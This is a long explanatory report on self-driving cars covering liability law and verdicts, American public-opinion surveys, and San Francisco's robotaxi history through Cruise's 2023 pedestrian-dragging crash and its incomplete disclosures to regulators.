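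The usual model for a compensation fund is the one Congress created for vaccine injuries in 1986. People apply to a special office of a federal court, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. Popular Science suggested similar treatment for self-driving cars in 2012, arguing that they, like vaccines, would make people safer only once most of the population used them. The comparison is weak on that point, because even one self-driving car can prevent an injury by avoiding a cyclist. A flat tax on each car would also charge careful and careless makers the same rate, so the fund would need to base each maker's charge on its crash record.

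Roberts and colleagues wrote that the federal government could limit liability by capping damages, banning claims under state law, or promising to cover part of the cost. Congress has limited liability for other industries, including nuclear power in 1957 and makers of small planes in 1994. Villasenor opposed doing so for self-driving cars because the federal government would have to guess the right standard and would impose its mistakes on every state. Marchant and Lindor were more sympathetic, but accepted that protection would reduce the incentive to make small safety improvements.

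Limiting lawsuits makes more sense when a regulator checks the product first, but NHTSA does not do this for automated driving. Abraham and Rabin wanted NHTSA to set performance standards, but a review of their article for the online law journal Jotwell describes them as pessimistic about the agency.

RAND also suggested a milder change, according to FleetOwner's *Self-driving truck*, in which courts would give more weight to a technology's benefits when deciding whether its maker is liable. A maker could then present evidence that its cars had prevented many crashes, which would address Marchant and Lindor's concern without taking away anyone's right to sue.

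### Promises, verdicts and settlements

Some carmakers have offered to accept liability without any new law. In October 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then head of Volvo, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo had no such car on sale at the time, so it had no claims to pay under the promise.

Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment for a car that people could buy. In 2022 it began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany, and said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while in control. At first Drive Pilot worked only on motorways, in good weather and at up to 60 km/h. In early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised version of its main luxury saloon, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to develop. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from crashes during automated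 parking. Both companies accepted liability in conditions where a serious crash was unlikely.

Tesla took the opposite position with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and held drivers responsible for supervising it. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

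McGee settled separately, and Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had not done enough to keep them watching the road, and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

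Before the Florida jury ordered it to pay $243 million, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Juries do not always blame the maker, and Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California. Tesla said it would appeal and that the Florida verdict would set back life-saving technology. It also argued that a pretrial agreement limited the punitive damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. In early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

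The jury was judging a driver-assistance system and assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver. For the same crash in a driverless car, the maker could owe the whole $129 million in compensation, before any punitive damages. Paying $243 million once every 200 million miles would add more than a dollar a mile to the cost of running a robotaxi, compared with 1 cent in the earlier example. Such awards are rare, and an appeal or a settlement often reduces them, but a company planning a driverless service has to consider how it would survive one.

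Robotaxi developers have tended to settle before a jury could decide. In 2018, General Motors settled with a motorcyclist who had collided with a test car from Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Cruise later settled, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, with a pedestrian whom one of its robotaxis had dragged along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Tesla also settled several other Autopilot cases after the Florida verdict. Confidential settlements keep a company's losses smaller and out of the news, but they set no precedent, so American courts have had little chance to decide how the test for a design defect applies to a car with no driver.

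The European Union's new product liability directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes defects easier to prove and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. European makers were already liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly includes it. A maker can also be liable for a defect that comes from a software update, or from what the system learns after the sale.

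If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the injured person shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to disprove what the court has presumed. The victim in the earlier example, who was pushing a bicycle, would probably not have to pay an expert to retrain the software.

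European makers may therefore lose more cases, but each should cost them less than in America, because European courts rarely award punitive damages. Companies can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries may remove that defence. In Germany, where the keeper of a vehicle is liable regardless of fault, the directive may matter most when the keeper's insurer tries to recover its money from the maker.

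### What liability has stopped and what it has shaped

Small planes are an example of liability stopping production. American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, one of the largest, stopped making planes with piston engines in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna soon returned to the market. Recession and competition from used planes had also hurt sales, but Cessna's return after the law changed is good evidence that liability had kept it out.

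No major self-driving car company has a similar history. Starsky's founder and Ford's chief executive gave other reasons for closing their self-driving ventures, and Uber resumed testing after the Tempe crash. Tesla kept running robotaxis in Texas after the Florida verdict.

Audi's Level 3 system for traffic jams is the closest case to a company dropping a self-driving system over liability. Audi announced it with the A8 saloon in 2017 but abandoned it in 2020 without ever activating it for customers. Press reports mentioned concern inside Audi about liability for crashes, but Europe also had no procedure for approving such a system until 2020, so it is hard to know how much liability contributed. Other companies may have quietly cancelled projects for fear of lawsuits, and no state has tested whether liability holds driverless cars back by giving them full immunity.

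In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to adopting safer cars. Trial lawyers did oppose the Senate's version of the 2017 federal bill, because they wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration. But this political dispute over the right to sue does not show that any company kept a finished car off the road for fear of lawsuits, and Waymo expanded without the bill.

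Liability has had a clearer influence on who deploys the cars and how. Companies owned by rich parents such as Alphabet and Amazon have an advantage because they are better able to survive a very large award of damages. Liability also gives carmakers a reason to keep selling Level 2 systems, which leave the driver with most of the blame, and to limit any promise to low speeds and easy roads.

RAND suggested that manufacturers could reduce their liability by offering cars as a service instead of selling them. A robotaxi company can clean the sensors, replace worn tyres and take a faulty car off the road the same day. A carmaker that sold a Level 4 car to a family would lose much of that control but could still have to pay for a crash years later. Liability may therefore be one reason people can hire a driverless car but not buy one. Fleets also suit the current technology, because robotaxis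 depend on detailed maps and remote staff, which are easier to provide in a few cities than everywhere a private owner might drive.

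## What the public demands of self-driving cars, 2014 to 2026

A company with permission, insurance and money for lawsuits still needs people to ride in its cars and neighbours to tolerate them. For more than ten years, surveys have found that about half of Americans or more are unwilling or afraid to ride in self-driving cars. Yet Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week, so survey answers may not reliably predict what people will do.

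### Fear and comfort in the surveys

The motoring organisation AAA has run one of the longest series of polls, asking American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | About 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

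Fear was already common in the first two surveys, which Augusta Free Press covered in *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported a rise to 73 per cent soon after the Tempe crash, which probably contributed to it. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reported a larger rise between 2022 and 2023, which is harder to explain. AAA did the 2023 survey in January, nine months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, so that incident can't have caused the rise.

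The latest fall in the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars, to 61 per cent in F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), may be due to chance. AAA interviewed 888 drivers that year, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, and two surveys of that size can differ by about six points without any real change in opinion. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that the share who would trust the car rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Most of the others were afraid, and the rest were unsure.

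The Pew Research Center has changed its questions over the years, so its results do not form a proper trend. In 2014, 48 per cent of Americans told Pew they would ride in a driverless car. In 2017 more than half said they would not want to, as did more than 60 per cent in late 2021. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Seven per cent answered "extremely" or "very", 16 per cent "somewhat", 28 per cent "not too" and 43 per cent "not at all" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

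A better measure of change is AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which uses the same definitions of the automation levels throughout. About 2,000 people answered each year, after watching a video about the levels. Trust in Level 2 to reduce crashes rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with robotaxis also fell, but comfort with automated trains rose. The question about robotaxis described a car that could drive itself anywhere at any time, which no company offers, so some people who rejected it might accept an existing service such as Waymo's in Phoenix.

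The public therefore has most confidence in automation that relies on a driver's attention, although engineers have worried about that reliance since Google's employees stopped watching the road. In a University of Texas survey, 74 per cent of Americans wanted to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something went wrong, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

Some polls suggest that Americans have warmed slightly to self-driving cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 26 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat enthusiastic about the cars' development. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which surveyed 1,112 US citizens in May 2026, put the figure at 32 per cent. The difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

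### People who have ridden

Five per cent of Pew's respondents said they had ridden in a driverless car. Of these, 40 per cent were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 per cent of those who had never ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

The University of Texas survey asked 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 whether they had ridden in a driverless car, and 7 per cent said they had. Pew had asked whether people "ever ride" in one, and someone who had tried one once on holiday might say no to that. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) found that 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, but only 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Men, graduates and people with high incomes were also more likely to have ridden in one, and the same groups were more comfortable with the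 cars.

Much of the gap between riders and non-riders may have existed before anyone got in, because nervous people avoid the first ride. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a first trip, or offer free trips to a random half of a group and compare the halves. A ride does not reassure everyone, since 60 per cent of Pew's riders did not call themselves very comfortable.

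### How much safer than a human driver

Psychologists have tried to find out how safe self-driving cars must be for people to accept them. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. They asked some respondents whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving cars, and asked the others the same about human-driven cars. They then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the existing one.

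Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) reached a similar conclusion from three studies of 4,566 people. They attributed the extreme demands to two biases, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs better than a person, and most people's belief that they drive better than average. In 1981, Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in the room. He found that 88 per cent of the Americans and 77 per cent of the Swedes considered themselves safer than the median driver, although only half of each group could have been.

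A driver who believes this will want a car that does more than improve on the average crash rate. Someone who thinks their own rate is 60 per cent below average, for example, will see a car that halves the average rate as less safe than their own driving.

Some of these drivers are correct, though, because a few very dangerous people raise the average. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over some long period and a tenth, who drinks, has eleven. The average is two, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as average. A self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, nearly double the rate of a careful driver. A car four or five times as safe as average would have 0.5 or 0.4, an improvement for everyone. The demand that Liu and colleagues found is therefore not obviously irrational.

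Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that drivers' illusion that they are better than average is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. YouGov's survey of May 2026 suggests that this illusion is a small part of the problem. When respondents were asked which was currently safer to ride in, 72 per cent chose a car they drove themselves and 8 per cent a driverless car. When the human driver was "an average person", which took respondents' opinion of their own driving out of the comparison, 65 per cent still chose the human and 7 per cent the driverless car.

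Waymo says that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which would make them more than five times as safe on that measure. If so, they already meet the lower of the two standards in Liu's study, although the study and Waymo's figure measure different risks. The more immediate difficulty is that few people believe the cars are safer at all. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the public to want them to be far safer than human drivers. "It's gotta be magnitudes safer," he said in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). He also thinks that companies would earn more trust by being open about what the cars cannot do.

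In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people, 42 per cent said they would never ride in a robotaxi even if told it was "100 percent safe", Hawkins reports in *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis*. They may not have believed the assurance, or they may have objected to something other than the danger.

### Who gets the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. People mostly blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but they blamed the human more when both had. The legal response to the Tempe crash followed the same pattern. Uber's software and its safety driver both failed, but prosecutors charged only the driver. The Florida jury in the Autopilot case also put two thirds of the fault on the driver.

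People may hold a robotaxi's maker responsible for a crash that another vehicle caused, because there is no human driver to share the blame. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,677 participants, reported in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025). Participants read about collisions in which one vehicle was not at fault. When that vehicle was self-driving, they paid more attention to it and more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash. They then judged its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. A company could therefore lose public support over crashes that no reasonable improvement to its software would have prevented.

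### The car that would sacrifice its passenger

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans, run in 2015, about a rarer kind of crash, in which a car can save pedestrians only by killing its passenger. In one survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for the car to swerve and kill its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

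Respondents wanted other people to buy such cars but preferred one that would protect them and their families. A law could resolve the conflict by imposing the same rule on every car. But respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 21 with such a law and 59 without it. The law might therefore increase deaths overall, if people kept driving themselves and had crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided.

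Awad and colleagues (2018) extended the work with the *Moral Machine*, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) objected that the website forced people to choose between such groups, and found that most people chose to treat everyone equally when given that option.

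These results are of doubtful practical relevance. They concern hypothetical crashes in which the car's software can predict exactly who will die, whereas the software in Tempe kept switching between classifying what it detected as a vehicle and as a bicycle. What people said in 2015 about buying a self-driving car is also weak evidence of whether they would hire one for ten minutes in 2026.

### The cost of waiting

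If the public insists on nearly perfect self-driving cars, people will die while waiting for them in crashes that less safe cars would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of RAND estimated how many. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They did this for 500 scenarios, which varied in how fast the cars spread, how much of the driving they did and how quickly they improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In some scenarios the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

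A simplified version shows why the difference is so large. The number of lives saved in a year is *D* × *s* × *r*, where *D* is the number of deaths if humans did all the driving, *s* is the share of driving that the new cars do, and *r* is the reduction in risk. This example assumes that *D* is 40,000 and that *s* grows by two percentage points a year from launch. Under one policy, the cars launch now, 10 per cent safer than humans, and improve steadily to 90 per cent safer in year 11. Under the other, they launch in year 11, already 90 per cent safer.

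| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Start now | About 321,000 |
| Wait until year 11 | About 151,000 |
| Start now, stop after a disaster in year 3, and restart in year 16 with cars 90 per cent safer | About 87,000 |

Only about 26,000 of the lives saved in the first row come from the first ten years, when the cars are few and not yet very good. Most of the advantage comes later, because an early start puts more self-driving cars on the road by the time they are excellent.

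The last row shows the main objection to starting early, which is that a disaster could turn the public against the cars for so long that waiting would have saved more lives. In this example, waiting is the better policy only if the chance of such a disaster exceeds about 73 per cent, but a shorter wait or a longer backlash would lower that figure. The example also assumes that cars improve just as fast whether or not they are in public service, and that nothing goes wrong after a late launch. Both assumptions favour waiting.

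The Tempe crash provides some evidence of how long a backlash lasts. AAA's measure of fear rose by ten points after the crash, but by 2022 it was lower than before the crash, and Uber resumed testing within nine months. But one death involving a test car is a mild case compared with what would happen if a software fault killed people in several cities on the same day.

It would also be hard to verify that a car was 10 per cent safer than a human driver. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles. To distinguish a 10 per cent improvement from luck, a fleet would have to drive more than 20 billion miles, over which human drivers would have caused about 270 deaths. Waymo had driven about 270 million miles by June 2026. Injuries are more common and would reveal an improvement sooner, but a regulator would have to assume that deaths followed the same pattern. Because it cannot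 detect a small improvement in deaths, a cautious regulator may have to ask for a large one.

### Jobs, privacy, noise and attacks on the cars

In 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that about 85 per cent of Americans expected driverless cars to cause job losses. Just over 46 per cent thought the cars would widen the gap between high and low incomes, and about 6 per cent thought they would narrow it (KPBS, 2026). The researchers used a Pew survey of 4,631 adults from late 2021 (HealthDay, 2026), when few Americans could have ridden in a robotaxi.

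Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* took the study to mean that people worried more about jobs than safety. The 85 per cent figure does not show this, since people can expect drivers to lose work and still worry more about safety. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 59 per cent of respondents named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and the same share named technical malfunctions. Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that job losses were the greatest fear in Britain. Unions have campaigned against self-driving cars over job losses.

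Opinions on privacy depend on who might be watching. In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 61 per cent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about data privacy in a fully self-driving car, and 68 per cent about hacking. But when YouGov asked people to compare a driverless taxi with an ordinary one, more listed extra privacy as an advantage (26 per cent) than lost privacy as a disadvantage (15 per cent). Passengers in a driverless taxi have no driver with them, but the operator's cameras can still record them. The cameras also film people on the pavement, who haven't chosen to ride. In 2025, Los Angeles police published a Waymo's video while looking for a hit-and-run driver.

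Noise has mattered mostly to people who live near where the cars park. In the summer of 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco car park woke the neighbours by honking at one another before dawn. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another car reversed towards them, and it soon changed the software. In Santa Monica, residents complained that reversing alarms sounded through the night at charging sites, and by the end of 2025 the dispute was in court.

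A few people have attacked the cars. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded at least 21 incidents in the two years to late 2018. People threw rocks at Waymo's test vehicles and slashed a tyre, and one man pointed a gun at a safety driver. He told police he hated the cars and mentioned the death in Tempe. In San Francisco, protesters disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in February 2024 a crowd burned an empty Waymo in Chinatown. Protesters against immigration raids burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Waymo suspended service in the area. In December 2026 InsideEVs reported that a man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymos for months.

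The attackers' motives ranged from fear of the technology to anger that had little to do with it. Robotaxis are easy targets because they often have nobody inside and will stop for anyone who stands in front of them. About a quarter of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, because they trusted it to stop. Rodney Brooks had predicted in 2017 that people would take advantage of this. The attacks have temporarily interrupted service in some places, but Waymo kept expanding in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

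### Riders and voters

In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 adults to choose between a human-driven and a driverless taxi of equal cost and convenience; 78 per cent chose the human driver and 9 per cent the driverless taxi. That spring, the price-comparison app Obi had found that Waymo's quoted fares in San Francisco averaged about $20, compared with roughly $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Yet enough people were paying extra for Waymo's driverless cars to keep the service growing.

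The two findings are compatible, because a robotaxi company needs only a small minority of the public to ride. The 7 per cent of American adults who told Pew they would be very or extremely comfortable amount to more than 18 million people. Waymo had nearly 3,800 cars in the spring of 2026. If only a tenth of those 18 million people lived where the cars ran, there would be nearly 500 of them for every car. Reluctance to ride would matter much more to a company trying to replace most private driving.

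In Los Angeles, opinions about safety are only loosely related to use. *Rise of the Machines* (2026), a USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 county residents, found that only 9 per cent rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents and 5 per cent had used an autonomous ride service in the past year. Only 12 per cent rated Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, yet 28 per cent had used them. Part of the difference in use is because Waymo covers a smaller area, as LAist noted. Some passengers also care about harassment and crime. Among women, 21 per cent considered autonomous rides safe from both, compared with 13 per cent for rides with a driver.

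The public can grow more willing to use a company's cars while liking the company less. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reported in October that Americans' impression of Waymo was declining while more of them would consider riding with it.

Permission for driverless cars is harder to win with the support of only a small minority, because people who never intend to ride in them can vote and still share the street with them. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 31 per cent of Americans supported allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, 51 per cent opposed it, and 71 per cent wanted more regulation. An earlier YouGov poll had found 56 per cent opposed.

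Opposition is weaker where the cars already run. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a market survey of more than 3,000 consumers, in which 52 per cent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere. Mass Transit reported a 2026 newspaper poll of 1,077 registered voters in San Francisco, where residents have had years to form a view. It found that 42 per cent considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18 per cent reacted negatively and 39 per cent had mixed feelings. Familiarity may have won people over, but Waymo also had reason to choose cities that would welcome it.

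Residents cannot become familiar with a driverless service until their city allows it. In a November 2026 poll, Toronto residents were willing to let Waymo test its cars only if a human driver stayed behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). Under that condition, Waymo could collect data on Toronto's streets, but residents would not find out what a ride without a driver is like.

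## Robotaxis in San Francisco and the end of Cruise, 2022 to 2024

Driverless taxis came to San Francisco without the city government's consent, because state agencies decide which companies may run them in California. Cruise, a San Francisco start-up that General Motors had bought in 2016, was charging for driverless rides in the city by June 2022. In August 2023 the state agencies let Cruise and its rival Waymo expand over the objections of the city's fire chief. By the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

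### Two permits and no veto

A company needs permission from two agencies to sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe enough for public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering a service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC, which also licenses ride-hailing companies such as Uber, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Each of its programmes requires a particular DMV permit:

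| Commission programme | DMV permit required | Safety driver | Fares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing | Required | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | Not required | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Required | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | Not required | Yes |

Companies in the two driverless programmes must also submit a plan for protecting passengers, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Because every programme depends on a DMV permit, the DMV can end a passenger service on its own.

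The city issues neither permit. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2023) described local officials' authority over the cars as limited. They could give evidence to the state agencies and ask them to reconsider, but they could not refuse to allow the cars.

### The fire department's log

The earliest incident in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports dates from April 2022, when a stopped rubbish lorry blocked the lane of an engine going to a fire at four in the morning. The crew would normally have driven round it, but a driverless Cruise car had stopped alongside the lorry in the oncoming lane. The engine could not move until the lorry's driver ran back.

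Mission Local (2023) reported that by August 8, 2023, the fire department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, most of them since May. In January, a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it advancing on hoses at a fire. During a windstorm in March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and dragged a fallen trolleybus wire up a hill on their roofs. The transit agency had already cut the power, without which the wire would have been far more dangerous. In June, a Waymo car blocked a fire engine inside its station for more than eight minutes before staff could get the car moved. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles".

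The city did not know how often the cars stopped unexpectedly because the operators would not disclose it, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). At a hearing on August 7, Cruise told the commission that its staff had needed to retrieve 177 stuck cars, the most serious kind of stop, in almost 2.1 million driverless miles between January 1 and July 18. In CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), the company attributed about 54 per cent of these cases to problems with the product and 17 per cent to remote staff who had told a car to stop unnecessarily. The rate had improved to one retrieval every 30,000 miles in June.

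Cruise also said that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73 per cent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. In a separate statement, Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. Waymo said its cars were designed to recognise emergency vehicles and give way, and that firefighters could call a 24-hour hotline, according to The Hustle's *Where there's smoke, there's an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire*.

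Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* calculated that the 55 reports amounted to less than one incident for every 60,000 miles the two companies drove, but found no comparable figure for human drivers. A low crash rate does not answer the firefighters' complaint, because a car can block a fire station without crashing. The number of blockages also grows with the fleet. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, thought San Francisco could take several thousand Cruise cars, perhaps ten times as many as it had. At the June retrieval rate and the year's average mileage per car, a fleet ten times as large would leave three or four cars stuck every day.

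On August 10 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that they could already offer such rides free, and Cruise stressed that the DMV, not the commission, controlled the number of cars. But fares made a large fleet worth running, so the city had reason to see the vote as a decision about expansion. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted a delay until the companies explained how they would keep out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer at Cruise until 2021 and did not recuse himself, Mission Local (2023) reported.

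The city asked the commission to suspend its decision while the city sought a rehearing. The city argued in the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023) that the commission should have tied its approval to the cars' performance.

Two more incidents followed within a week of the vote. On August 14, according to a fire department report covered by SFist (2023), Cruise cars delayed an ambulance at the scene of a crash in which another vehicle had gravely injured a pedestrian. The pedestrian died, and Cruise denied that its cars had contributed. On August 17, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, and its passenger went to hospital. About a week after the other state agency had allowed Cruise to expand, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet during an investigation, and Cruise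 agreed (Hetzner, 2023).

### The crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise hired two firms to review the crash that ended its driverless service, and published their reports (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the firms' timelines and judged the car more harshly than they had.

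At about 9.29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. On the far side of the junction, a woman began crossing against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

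She got clear of the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's software was tracking her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path, so the robotaxi did not slow down. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, and its driver later fled.

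The impact carried her over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed 21.5 feet in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then its software was tracking her only intermittently. The software sent a braking command a quarter of a second before contact because it had detected something in the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car would have avoided her by braking when she landed, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. A human driver who reacted only when she landed would almost certainly have been too late, but Exponent accepted that some drivers would have seen the Nissan hit her and braked.

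The car's response to the collision was less excusable. Its software used a record of nearby objects from just before the impact to determine which part of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors that supplied this record detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software looked for a place to stop further on.

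The car had run over the woman and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. Her body was making the wheels slip, and the software eventually classified the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

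Exponent found no broken sensor or computer, and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car had carried out a manoeuvre meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", but in circumstances its designers had not provided for. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the lane so quickly because people had been complaining about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, public pressure had made the engineering harder, because the car now had to judge when moving was more dangerous than staying put.

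The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Some later accounts wrongly report that she died, including the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, which refers to a "pedestrian fatality".

### What Cruise disclosed

Early press coverage blamed the robotaxi alone and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives focused on correcting this, at first without knowing about the dragging. They showed reporters a video that ended at impact and told them the car had then stopped immediately. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and senior managers discussed it that morning. The press team kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon.

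More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed the DMV and the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, later that day. The company planned to play the full 45-second video and answer questions. In both meetings the internet connection faltered, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the whole video that afternoon. The DMV said it had seen only footage ending at the first stop and had learned about the rest from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full version, but a search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

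NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first written report left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in its second, a week later, the company said it had nothing to add. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its third report, in November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

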